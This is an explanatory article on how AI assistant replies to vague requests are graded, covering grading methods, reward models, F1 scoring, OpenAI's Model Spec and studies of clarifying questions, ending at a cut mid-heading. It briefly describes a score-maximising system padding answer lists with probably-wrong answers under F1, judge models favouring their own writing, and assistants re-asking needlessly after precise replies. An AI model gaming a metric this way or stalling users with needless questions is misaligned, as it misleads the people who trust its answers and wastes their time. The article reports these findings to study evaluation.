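# Grading AI answers to ambiguous requests: direct answers, clarifying questions and what preference data record

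## Underspecified requests and how answers to them are graded

People often send AI assistants such as ChatGPT requests that leave out something the best reply depends on, such as "Is coffee good for you?" Researchers call these requests underspecified, or simply vague. The assistant has to guess what the person needs, or ask. Somebody later grades the reply, to compare assistants or to train a better one, and the grader usually knows no more about the person than the assistant did. Researchers disagree about what a good reply is. Some want the assistant to answer at once, some want it to ask first, and some want it to ask only when the question is worth the user's effort. Others think the problem is the grading, and would tell the grader who is asking before they grade the reply.

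Suppose a healthy student and someone with high blood pressure ask an assistant the same five-word question about coffee, and both get a reply about antioxidants and mental alertness. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) imagined this reply when they used the coffee example in *Contextualized Evaluations*. It is a decent reply for the student. *Coffee's Impact on Health and Well-Being* reports that coffee drinkers have a lower risk of most major causes of death. Palatini (2026) argues in *Debating coffee and hypertension* that coffee may raise the risk of chronic high blood pressure, but still accepts that most healthy adults can drink it safely.

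The patient needed a different answer. Stein, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Lifestyle Changes for the Treatment of Hypertension*, cite trials in which 200–300 mg of caffeine, roughly two or three cups of coffee, raised systolic pressure in people with hypertension by about 8 mm Hg within an hour, and the rise lasted at least three hours. In their 2025 guideline, US cardiologists advise people with severe uncontrolled hypertension to drink no more than one cup a day. *The Role of Xenobiotic Caffeine on Cardiovascular Health* describes a study in which people with moderate to severe hypertension who drank two or more cups a day had about twice the risk of cardiovascular death of those who drank none. The study found no such link in people with normal or mildly raised pressure. Graders should therefore mark the reply well if they picture the student and mark it down if they picture the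 patient, so they can disagree without either being mistaken.

Knowing the person's blood pressure would not settle the answer either. In Palatini's own cohort, heavy coffee drinkers with a gene variant that slows the breakdown of caffeine were three times as likely to develop established hypertension as abstainers with the same variant. Among people who break caffeine down quickly, heavy drinkers had about a third of the abstainers' risk. An assistant could reasonably ask about blood pressure but hardly about the gene, since few people know which variant they carry. Almost any request leaves something out, so the practical question is whether the missing fact would change the reply enough to matter.

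### What a request can leave out

Malaviya and colleagues sort requests by how much they leave open. An incomplete request lacks essential information, as in "What is the best team in the league?", which doesn't say which league. An ambiguous request has two or more distinct readings. For example, "What is a transformer?" could be about electrical equipment or a kind of neural network. The answer to a subjective request, such as "Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century?", depends on personal values. An open-ended request, such as "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?", is clear enough but allows many good replies of different length, depth and emphasis. A request can fit more than one category. The league question is also subjective, because "best" could mean recent form, trophies or the strength of the squad.

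The coffee question is hard to classify in this scheme. A labeller might well call it open-ended, because its words have one reading and an assistant can write a sensible general reply without knowing anything more. But the best reply depends on a fact about the asker. Such cases make underspecified requests hard to count, because the label depends on whether the labeller considers only the wording or also the person asking.

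Other researchers classify underspecified requests differently. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, separate an unclear goal from missing details. "Help me work on this text" might be a request for a translation or for a summary, whereas "recommend a laptop" has a clear goal but no budget. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, have a category for perspective and granularity, which includes questions that look complete at first sight, such as when the First World War broke out. That could have one date in the political sense and another in the military sense. Researchers also use "ambiguous" for anything vague. The narrow sense, words with two or more distinct readings, is worth keeping separate because an assistant can often answer both of two readings but can't cover every budget a laptop buyer might have.

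### What the assistant can do

An assistant can respond to a vague request in four broad ways. It can give a direct answer based on one reading of the request. It can give a multi-reading answer (some papers call this an "Overton" response), such as a paragraph on coffee for healthy adults followed by one on coffee for people with high blood pressure. It can ask a clarifying question before answering, such as "Do you have hypertension?" Or it can refuse, perhaps by referring the person to a doctor.

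*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which tests agents that search for material and write long research reports, distinguishes between agents that state an assumption and continue, and agents that fail to detect missing information. Both give a direct answer based on one reading of the request, but only a stated assumption ("I'm taking it that you have no heart or blood pressure problems") gives the user a chance to object.

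Many assistants answer a request and then add a question at the end, so graders need a rule for these mixed replies. Zhang and colleagues count them as answers. Under their rule, a reply is a question only if its main purpose is to get information and it does not also attempt the full task. The same assistant would appear to ask far more often under a looser rule. Researchers call it over-asking when an assistant asks although an answer would have served, and under-asking when it answers although it needed to ask. Both terms assume that someone knows which requests needed a question, but the grader of a vague request often does not.

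### Four ways of grading a reply

Graders can be people or language models. Human graders, called annotators, are paid to compare or score replies. Malaviya and colleagues, for instance, hired theirs through the recruitment site Prolific and paid $1.75 per example, allotting seven minutes to each. A language model that does the same job, called a judge model, costs less and can grade on a larger scale. Either kind of grader can use any of four methods, and each method involves an assumption about what the user wanted.

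**Comparison of two replies.** The grader sees the request and two replies, then picks the better one or sometimes declares a tie. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives typical instructions for a judge model, which is told to weigh helpfulness, accuracy and depth of explanation. The template has slots for the question and each reply, but none for the person who asked. A grader comparing two replies about coffee therefore has to imagine who asked. The method works only if everyone who might have typed the request would rank the replies the same way, or if the grader happens to imagine the right person.

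Factors unrelated to the user can also influence graders. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) lists findings from earlier research on judge models: their verdicts shift with the order of the replies, and they favour longer replies and their own writing. These biases probably matter more when the request gives the grader little else to judge by.

Developers use comparisons to train assistants as well as to rank them. Each comparison yields a preference pair, which is two replies to one request with a label for the preferred one. A reward model learns from many such labels to score any reply. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic procedure in three steps: train a language model that can follow requests, collect people's preferences and train a reward model on them, then adjust the language model so that its replies earn higher scores.

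The usual way to fit the scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability. Write x for the request, A and B for the two replies, and r for the score:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points for A gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labels in the data as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score has no meaning on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes the reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons rather than an absolute measuring device.

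For a vague request, x contains the text of the request, which in the coffee case is identical for the student and the patient, so the model must give a reply the same score for both. The people who supplied the labels faced the same ambiguity. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists possible ambiguity, time pressure and cultural context among the conditions under which annotators judge, and notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree.

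**Numerical rating.** The grader sees one reply and gives it a number. The template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* uses a score from 1 to 10 on helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Helpfulness depends more on who is asking than accuracy and clarity do, so giving a single score means assuming a single user. A grader who knows who the user is can rate the reply for that person. Malaviya and colleagues had a judge model rate the same reply from 1 to 5 for several kinds of user, such as a complete beginner and an expert, which shows how the rating depends on the user.

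Ratings and comparisons do not measure quite the same thing, even with the same graders. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on disagreement between annotators, Xu and Jurgens (2026) report that the two formats capture related but distinct judgements, and that fine-grained scales produce more disagreement than two-way labels. Some of the spread in ratings of a vague request may therefore come from the scale rather than from the missing information.

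A **checklist or rubric** is a list of criteria written in advance, and the grader decides whether the reply meets each one. According to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), this method is attractive because each request can have its own list, and the grader makes yes-or-no decisions instead of comparing replies head-to-head or calibrating a numerical scale. Developers also use these lists to produce training rewards.

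A rubric makes grades more consistent by having its author, rather than each grader, guess about the user. If the author had the student in mind, no item will mention blood pressure, and every grader will give a high mark to a reply that fails the patient. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* examines a case where the rubric's author knows more than the assistant. The researchers took complete requests, left out or obscured details, and scored the resulting reports on how much of the user's original need they covered. For a large share of requests, coverage fell when a single key detail was lost. Removing limits on scope or obscuring technical terms did the most damage, while removing the user's preferences usually did less. The researchers found no evidence that the agents made up more of their cited claims. The reports were sound but didn't address what the user had wanted, so they would lose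 marks under a rubric that fits the full request, whether or not that is fair.

**Match to a reference answer.** The grader, often a simple program, checks the reply against a stored correct answer. This is the cheapest method, but it relies on the most assumptions, including that the request has only one reading and that the stored answer fits it. Huang and colleagues take their title from a question in Natural Questions, a widely used benchmark: "Who is the richest club in the championship?" The stored answer is Manchester City, so OpenAI's GPT-4o was marked wrong for answering Leicester City. But the question doesn't specify the championship, the measure of wealth or the year, and "the Championship" is also the name of English football's second division, where Leicester has played in recent years.

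The same thing happens with questions about pictures. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) gives the example "How big can this plant become?", where the stored answer might be a height and a correct reply might be a diameter. Accuracy on such items partly measures whether the model shares the habits of the person who wrote the answers. To measure the size of this effect, Huang and colleagues had a language model rewrite vague benchmark questions to point clearly to the stored answer, then tested models on the new versions. On HotpotQA, whose questions need several steps of reasoning, GPT-4o's score for overlap with the stored answer rose from 34.6% to 51.8%. The rewriting model could see the stored answers, so Huang and colleagues treat the gain as an upper bound. Scores changed much less on TriviaQA, whose quiz questions mostly include the necessary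 details, and one of the two models tested did slightly worse.

A benchmark can store more than one answer to a question. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) computes a separate reference answer for each reading of a vague financial question, and also scores the basis that the reply states for its figure. A reply based on an unexpected reading can then earn credit if it states that reading. This works when the readings are few and the answers are numbers, but it would be hard to do for the mRNA summary.

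A clarifying question scores poorly under the last two methods unless the designer has planned for it, because it contains no answer to match and meets none of the criteria for content.

### How common the problem is

Published counts run from under 2% of requests to over three quarters.

| Source | What they looked at | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaviya and colleagues | 3,580 queries from five benchmarks | Ambiguous | 1.9% |
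| | | Incomplete | 18.3% |
| | | Subjective | 18.7% |
| | | Open-ended | 76.2% |
| | | Three models agree that context is needed | 52.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5,000 queries to a commercial assistant | Lacks critical information | over half |
| Huang and colleagues | TriviaQA (quiz questions) | Underspecified | 15.9% |
| | FRAMES (multi-step questions) | Underspecified | 53.4% |
| *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* | E-VQA (questions about images) | Missing attribute, time or place | 59% |
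| | InfoSeek (questions about images) | Missing attribute, time or place | 47% |

GPT-4o assigned the labels in the first four rows and could give a query more than one, so those shares cannot be added up. It also labelled 27.5% of the queries closed-ended, meaning they call for one short answer.

The figures that seem furthest apart are the 1.9% of queries that Malaviya and colleagues found ambiguous and the "over half" that Zhang and colleagues found lacking critical information. Much of the gap comes from different definitions. An ambiguous query has words with two or more readings, which is rare. Zhang and colleagues' category is closer to the queries that GPT-4o labeled incomplete, which made up 18%.

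Differences in definition can have a large enough effect to explain the rest too. Malaviya and colleagues also gave the same 3,580 queries to three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and asked whether it would be helpful to know more about the user, the purpose or the preferred form of the reply. All three said yes for 1,881 queries, or 52.5%, nearly triple the share under the other question. "Helpful to know" is a generous test, by which even "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?" needs context, because a schoolchild and a doctor would want different explanations.

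Zhang and colleagues state in their introduction that over half of their 5,000 queries were underspecified, but they do not give the rule they used, so it is hard to tell how readily they counted a query as underspecified. The way they chose complete queries for VagueBench, their test of whether models ask when they should, suggests an answer. A query passed the filter for detail only if a competent assistant could answer it well without asking anything. "Help me write an email", with no recipient or subject, failed. Most of the initial 100,000 or so queries were removed for other reasons, such as length, unsafe content, or being greetings, test messages or fragments of an earlier conversation. About 12% reached the filter for detail, roughly half of those had too little of it, and 5% of the initial set passed the whole selection. If Zhang and colleagues applied a similar standard to their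 5,000 queries, "over half" is about what one would expect.

The measured rate also depends on which queries are sampled. Huang and colleagues applied one definition and one classifier to four benchmarks and found rates from 16% to 53%, depending on who wrote the questions and why. That range is as wide as the gap between the rates for incomplete queries and queries that need context. Of the 3,580 benchmark queries, 2,500 come from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people put their own questions to competing models, so the benchmark sample is closer to live use than its name suggests. Its queries may still be tidier than those typed into a live assistant, which could explain part of the difference between the two main counts. The 5,000 live queries all come from a single platform. Nobody has applied one rule to both samples, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from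 definition and how much from sampling.

The labels are also noisy. The classifier that Huang and colleagues used was right about 74% of the time on questions with known labels, and some of its verdicts look doubtful. For example, it flagged a question about who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed a certain composer's father, because historians dispute the cause of death. A clarifying question would not help there, since the asker's meaning is clear and the uncertainty is in the historical record. Malaviya and colleagues had people check the follow-up questions that the models had proposed for 154 of the queries, and most annotators agreed that about 76% of the questions were important. So the models seem to flag somewhat more missing context than people do.

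The most useful number for grading would be the share of requests where the missing fact would change which reply is best. None of these counts measures that directly. The 52.5% figure is probably the closest, but it is probably too high. The choice of count affects how often an assistant would interrupt users. One that asked only about words with two readings would interrupt about one user in fifty, while one that asked whenever context might help would interrupt about half.

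## The case for answering directly

Answering at once, without a clarifying question, seems to be the right policy for many everyday requests. The argument for it has four premises. Most vague requests have one reading that is much more likely than the others. An answer based on that reading is useful immediately, and if the guess was wrong, the answer shows the user what to correct. A clarifying question delays every user, including those the assistant would have understood anyway, and it may ask for something the user doesn't know. Finally, a wrong guess is easy to correct if the assistant states its assumption.

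The argument depends mostly on the last premise, as counting messages shows. Suppose ten people ask about colleges in Rochester. Nine mean the city in New York and one means the city in Minnesota. If the assistant asks which Rochester they mean, all ten have to write a second message before they get an answer. If it answers for New York and says so, only the person who meant Minnesota has to write again. Even if the group were split evenly, guessing would require five extra messages and asking would require ten. Correcting a wrong guess takes one message, and so does replying to a question, so a stated guess never requires more messages from users than a question does, however unsure the assistant is.

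The count leaves out the effort of reading a wrong answer, the chance that the user doesn't notice the mistake, and any harm done before it is corrected. Most of the disagreement about direct answers is over how serious these problems are, and people who want assistants to ask clarifying questions selectively use a formula to weigh them.

Even researchers who want assistants to ask more clarifying questions give direct answers some priority. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) train models to ask such questions, using language models to simulate users. When a clarifying question and a direct answer would satisfy the same number of simulated users, the researchers label the direct answer as the better reply, to discourage unnecessary questions.

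### Where the premises hold and where they fail

**A likely reading.** The Rochester example comes from the Model Spec, a public document in which OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version pairs sample requests with good and bad replies (OpenAI, 2025). The good reply here lists colleges in Rochester, New York, and invites the user to say if they meant a different Rochester. OpenAI marks the question "Do you mean Rochester, New York, or Rochester, Minnesota?" as a violation. But it approves of asking, and marks a guess as the violation, when the request is "Who's on the roster of the giants?", which could refer to a baseball team in San Francisco, an American football team in New York or a baseball team in Tokyo. Guessing would save messages there too, so OpenAI presumably also considers the harm of giving people the wrong roster.

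It is hard to know how many vague requests resemble Rochester and how many resemble the Giants. Some evidence comes from NQ-Open, a collection of real Google searches for which up to five annotators each supplied an answer. In 2020 Min and colleagues built AmbigQA from part of NQ-Open by asking annotators to look for other readings of its questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi report that these annotators marked about 56% of the questions as ambiguous and found 2.6 times as many answers to them as NQ-Open had. The original annotators had therefore missed more than half of the valid answers, which suggests that people tend to settle on one reading without thinking of the others.

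But they don't always settle on the same one. In NQ-Open's development set, 42% of the questions had more than one distinct answer from the original annotators, although some differed only in formatting. The 56% is also far above the 1.9% of queries that Malaviya and colleagues found ambiguous, probably because AmbigQA's annotators looked for second answers and counted a question as ambiguous whenever they found one. Many of those extra readings may be ones that hardly any user has in mind.

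In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer wants Python code translated into JavaScript. The good reply is the translated code, with a comment at the top to explain that it is meant for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser. The developer gets working code immediately and, if they wanted a browser version, can see what to change.

The premise fails when someone asks for help with a Valentine's card for their husband. OpenAI's example of a bad reply is a generic love letter with a blank for the husband's name, and its example of a good reply asks about tone and shared memories. A draft can't include memories the assistant doesn't have, so the user has to write a second message whether the assistant guesses or asks. A bad draft could still help with tone, since the user might only realise on reading it that they wanted a funny card.

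Some clarifying questions are hard to answer. Most people couldn't answer one about the caffeine gene. In the JavaScript case, the developer asked for code and nothing else, perhaps because a program will receive the output, and a program couldn't answer a question about which environment the code will run in. Other questions are easy to answer. In an OpenAI example, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The user probably has the bottle and can read out the name in seconds, whereas a guess of ibuprofen, which OpenAI marked as a violation, could hurt somebody.

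Someone who meant Rochester, Minnesota, but got an answer about another Rochester loses a few seconds. But OpenAI also mentions financial transactions, and a text for the user's spouse that goes to an ex. If the assistant states its assumption only when it reports having sent the text, the user finds out too late to stop it. The argument that mistakes are easy to correct is therefore much stronger for answers than for actions.

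### What developers publish on guessing and asking

OpenAI first released the Model Spec in May 2024 (*SpecEval*, 2025). At the time, it said it intended to use the Spec as guidelines for researchers and AI trainers who work on human feedback. The Spec's rules on guessing are therefore relevant to grading as well as to the assistant's behaviour, and a trainer who follows them should mark down the question about Rochester.

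In the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which Mowshowitz outlined in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the rule was "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". It was a guideline, the weakest kind of rule in the Spec, which context alone can override. By October 2025 OpenAI had added "Consider uncertainty" to the start of the rule's title. The assistant was supposed to look first for the missing information in the conversation, in files or on the web, and to ask the user only if it was still uncertain. Even then, it was usually supposed to "take a stab at fulfilling the request" and tell the user what further information would help. OpenAI made exceptions where the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task was too ambiguous. It also warned that trivial questions waste people's time, and suggested stating an assumption instead. This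 policy is close to the position that assistants should answer directly, with exceptions for most of the failures described above.

Another rule in the same version fits the case for answering directly less well. OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes when the assistant is uncertain, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It listed unclear user intent among the causes of uncertainty. If a stated assumption counts as a hedge, a wrong guess is worse than no answer, and presumably worse than a question. Guessing could then turn out worse than asking, which was impossible in the message count. OpenAI attached no numbers to the ranks, so a grader can't use them to work out how confident the assistant should be before it guesses.

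In the Giants example, OpenAI approved of a reply that gives the San Francisco roster if the assistant remembers that the user is a fan of that team. Without that memory, it marked almost the same reply as a violation. A grader who sees only the request and the reply can't tell whether the assistant had good reason to choose that team or just guessed correctly.

OpenAI revised the Spec again on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI) explains that models now take more consequential actions and need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a new subsection on how the model should use past conversations, memories and other context to work out what people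 want.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), which compares the new text with the old, says that a model facing an ambiguous question should cover all the readings if it can and seek clarification as needed. It should also check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the model should disclose its assumption or ask when context leaves something unclear, the matter is sensitive or an action is costly. The example is an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first if the payee's bank details have changed.

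The revision seems to favour answers that cover several readings of a request more than the 2025 version did, and to put more weight on telling users what the model has assumed. OpenAI now warns explicitly against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The change may be modest in practice, since Mowshowitz considers the two versions similar overall. Models may also still leave some guesses unstated. In Mowshowitz's summary, they should work what they know about the user into a reply silently or naturally where possible. Users can then object to a guess only if the reply reveals it, as a roster does when it names the team.

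Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives less specific direction. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the company replaced its earlier guidance in January 2026, moving away from a simple list of principles. Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that it generally prefers good values and judgement to "strict rules and decision procedures", and most of the document describes factors for Claude to weigh. Two graders could weigh the same factors and still disagree about Rochester. OpenAI's examples settle that case but help little with requests that fall between Rochester and the Giants. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples in the 2026 revision have obvious answers and teach little about the difficult cases.

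These documents describe what developers want, and their models often behave differently. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

### Answering several readings at once

The second form of the position is a multi-reading answer, in which the assistant answers at once but covers more than one reading of the request. OpenAI's 2025 examples include a user who gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. The bad reply is a one-line diagnosis, while the good reply explains the most typical cause, lists some others, and describes when the user should see a doctor.

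A multi-reading answer has an advantage over a guess or a question when people don't know which case applies to them. Someone with high blood pressure who has never had it measured will say no if the assistant asks "Do you have hypertension?", and will see nothing to correct if it states that it is assuming a healthy reader. They would at least learn from a multi-reading answer that blood pressure matters, and they might get it checked.

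An answer that covers several readings of a request works best when there are few readings and the answer to each is short. The number of cases can grow quickly, since three missing yes-or-no facts give eight.

AmbigQA consists of questions like that, with answers of a few words, so researchers can score a whole set of answers automatically. They compare the system's list with the list of valid answers that annotators collected. Precision is the share of the system's answers that are valid, and recall is the share of the valid answers that the system found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

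F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the system lists n answers, of which c are valid, and the question has m valid answers, this simplifies to 2c / (n + m). The table shows the result for a question with three valid answers.

| The system's list | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, valid | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Three answers, all valid | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
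| Six answers, three valid | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Nine answers, three valid | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A list in which half the answers are wrong beats a single correct answer, and the two tie only when the list reaches nine answers.

The simplified formula also shows when adding another answer raises the expected score. An answer with probability p of being valid adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so the expected score rises whenever p is more than half the current score. A system at 0.50 gains by adding any answer with more than a 25% chance of being valid. Because F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold never rises above 50%. A system that aims for the highest score will therefore often include answers that are probably wrong, which is undesirable in an assistant that people trust.

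When a question has only one valid answer, adding a wrong answer to the right one lowers a system's score from 1 to 0.67. AmbigQA's test set has 788 such questions out of 1,960, so a system that padded every list would lose much of what it gained on the other 1,172, which have 3.7 valid answers on average.

Zhang, Knox and Choi keep F1 but limit the length of the lists. In one comparison, a model that only gives direct answers produces 20 candidates for each question, and they keep the most frequent ones, up to the number of valid answers. Precision then equals recall, and the model can't pad its list. This works in a benchmark, but an assistant in live use can't know how many valid answers there are. Zhang, Knox and Choi also count the turns in each conversation separately, because F1 doesn't measure the user's time.

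F1 has another fault, which works against direct answers. It counts every valid answer equally, however few people want it. Suppose 90% of the people who type a question have one reading in mind, and two other readings have 5% each. An assistant that answers the common reading satisfies 90% of them and one that answers a rare reading satisfies 5%, yet both score 0.50. To measure how many people a reply helps, rather than how many meanings it covers, a benchmark would have to record how common each reading is among users. A judge model that reads whole replies may score them differently.

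### Objections to answering directly

A reading that is likely overall may be unlikely for some users. Zhang, Knox and Choi show GPT-4 and Google's Gemini each answering a question on one assumed meaning of the word "football". Whichever meaning a model picks, mostly the same people get the wrong answer each time. A policy that is right for 80% of users could be wrong nearly every time for the other 20%. The message count doesn't show this, because it totals the corrections across all users. Memory of earlier conversations helps, as with the Giants fan, but only once the assistant has learned the relevant fact, so a new user in Minnesota would still have to correct it.

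A more serious problem is that users may not notice a wrong assumption. Anyone who wanted colleges in Minnesota will spot the words "New York". An experienced developer who reads that some code is meant for Node.js will know whether it suits them, but a beginner may not. People often ask about things they don't understand, so those who most depend on a correct guess may be the least able to spot a wrong one. If the assistant guesses wrong for ten users in a hundred and half of them don't notice, five leave with the wrong answer. That hardly matters for a list of colleges, but it would be unacceptable for a question about medication. The case for answering directly is therefore strongest when a mistake is easy to see or does little harm.

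Answering several readings avoids some of these mistakes but leaves the reader to find the relevant part. The full rosters of all three Giants teams would contain roughly a hundred names, and any one fan would have no use for most of them. A sensible compromise is to answer the likeliest reading in full and mention the others in a sentence, as OpenAI's good reply about Rochester does. Many users would probably prefer that to three complete lists. But a reply earns no credit under F1 for mentioning a reading without answering it, so on a question with three valid answers this one would score 0.50, the same as a reply that ignored the other readings.

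## The case for asking first

People who want assistants to ask first doubt that a wrong guess is easy to correct. The user may not notice the mistake, and even if they object, the assistant may keep relying on its first interpretation of the request.

### Checking what the speaker meant

The idea that listeners should check before going on comes from research on conversation. In *Contributing to Discourse*, Clark and Schaefer (1989) argue that each contribution to a conversation has two phases. Someone says something, and then everyone involved tries to reach a shared belief that the listeners have understood the speaker "well enough for current purposes". Psychologists call this process grounding. For example, a librarian who is asked for a book on transformers might reply, "The electrical kind?"

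Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, point out that understanding can never be perfect, so speakers stop checking once they understand each other well enough for what they are doing. How much checking is enough depends on what is at stake. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, gives the example of a man who hates being stood up in public places and so wants strong evidence that the other person has understood him.

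A direct answer can also ground a request, because it gives the user evidence of how the assistant read it. So under this theory, an assistant doesn't need to ask about every vague request. A question is better when the user would get that evidence too late or couldn't interpret it.

### What users leave out

Medical advice has both problems. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read a description of symptoms, imagined having them at home, and decided what kind of care to seek and which conditions might be responsible. Three groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or a trusted health website.

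When given the full written descriptions, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models named at least one relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and did worse than the control group.

Bean and colleagues compared models that had read the whole case with people who had read it and then talked to a model. The models' diagnostic accuracy was 94.9%, while the people's, based on what they wrote down at the end, was 34.5%. Later papers sometimes describe this result loosely. Zhang and colleagues, for example, write in their paper on VagueBench that accuracy fell to 34.5% when symptoms were underspecified, but Bean and colleagues did not remove any symptoms.

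In the conversation logs, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, or about 69% on average. So accuracy fell by roughly 26 percentage points because no relevant condition came up, and by at least another 34 because participants didn't include one that had. A clarifying question could directly reduce only the first loss. It might indirectly reduce the second, since the models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation and only a third of the suggestions were correct. A model with more information might have given people fewer wrong options to choose from.

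Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the opening message gave only part of the information the model needed. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16, sometimes because the model had asked. Patients may not know which symptoms are important, so doctors interview them. This is probably the best argument for asking first. Someone who doesn't know that a stiff neck matters gets little use from a stated assumption about it, but almost anyone can say whether they have one.

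Two participants in the study sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. But the study did not compare a model that asks questions with one that doesn't, so it doesn't show how many of the lost diagnoses a few good questions would have saved.

### Whether assistants recover from a wrong guess

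Counting messages favoured direct answers on the assumption that a user who corrects a guess then gets a good answer. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this assumption by splitting complete instructions into pieces. One was a school maths problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs when he can make 20 an hour and some of them melt. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready for the snowball fight, then adds at most one fact per message, such as the rate of melting. The assistant can respond however it likes, and a wrong answer doesn't end the conversation.

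The researchers ran this on 15 models and six kinds of task, including code, database queries and summaries, with ten attempts at each instruction. On average, the models lost 39% of their score with the complete instruction. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list, the models kept 95% of that score, so the loss comes mostly from receiving the information bit by bit and little of it from the rewording. The gap between the models' best and worst attempts at the same instruction also more than doubled when the information came in pieces.

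Answering too soon seems to be part of the reason. In the code and maths tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth scored an average of 30.9, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Laban and colleagues think that models fill the gaps with assumptions and then keep them even when the user supplies the real facts. The models' code supports this, since even correct programs were 27% longer when the instruction was split across a conversation than when it was given all at once.

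The comparison between early and late answers is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Each conversation ended as soon as the model got the answer right, so if the researchers measured progress against the messages exchanged, any correct first attempt would count as late because it came at the end. The timing was also left to the models, so the problems they answered early may have differed from those they answered late.

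The simulated user also supplied a new fact after every reply, whether or not the assistant had asked for one. The experiment therefore shows that early guesses are hard to undo, but not that asking questions helps. It even gives a reason to doubt that it does, because an assistant that asks a question also receives its information in two messages. Laban and colleagues tested two models on some instructions split into two to eight pieces. Two pieces were enough to cause the problem, so an assistant that asks a good question may still make poor use of the reply.

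More recent work supports the same conclusion. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, built a system that reads a model's internal state to detect when the user hasn't said enough, and holds back the model's answer until they have. The system's success rate came within 0.08 of what it would have achieved with perfect detection, but across four models it did not reliably beat letting the model respond as usual. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that the remaining weakness is mostly in how models use clarifications.

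In Laban and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's score rose from 59 to 77 when the simulated user restated everything in a final message, still below the 93 it scored with the complete instruction. An assistant that asks first should perhaps restate the whole request, including the new facts, before answering.

### Tests that reward asking

Several benchmarks treat a clarifying question as the correct response. An early one, CLAMBER (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024), contains about 12,000 queries, each labelled as ambiguous or not, with a suggested question for the ambiguous ones. Some labels come from older datasets, including AmbigQA. GPT-4 proposed others, which people then checked. Five linguistic experts later reviewed the data. The models tested, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, were poor at spotting ambiguity, and worked examples or step-by-step reasoning helped only slightly.

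Those models are now mainly of historical interest, but CLAMBER has a problem that later benchmarks share: it gives the same label to queries that need a clarifying question and queries that don't. It labels "Tell me about the source of Nile" ambiguous because there is also a board game of that name, and it suggests asking whether the user means the river or the game. Hardly anyone who types this means the game. By the standard OpenAI applied to Rochester in 2025, an assistant should describe the river and perhaps mention the game. "Tell me how to reach New York" gets the same label, but it does need a question, because an assistant can't give a useful route without a starting point.

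*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looks at what happens after the first clarifying question. It contains 1,020 ambiguous queries, each continued with six kinds of simulated user. The assistant should answer if the user replies precisely or refuses to say more, and ask again if the user is vague, goes off topic, contradicts themselves or gets facts wrong.

Luo and colleagues conclude that models ask too little, but their results also show models often asking too much. When the user gave a precise reply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked again in 63% of cases. When the user refused to answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked again in 86%. The mix of users also favours asking. An assistant that always asked would be right on every opening query, because all of them are ambiguous, and then right for four of the six kinds of user. It would score 67% at the second step, ahead of OpenAI's o3 at 64%.

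### AskBench and its reward

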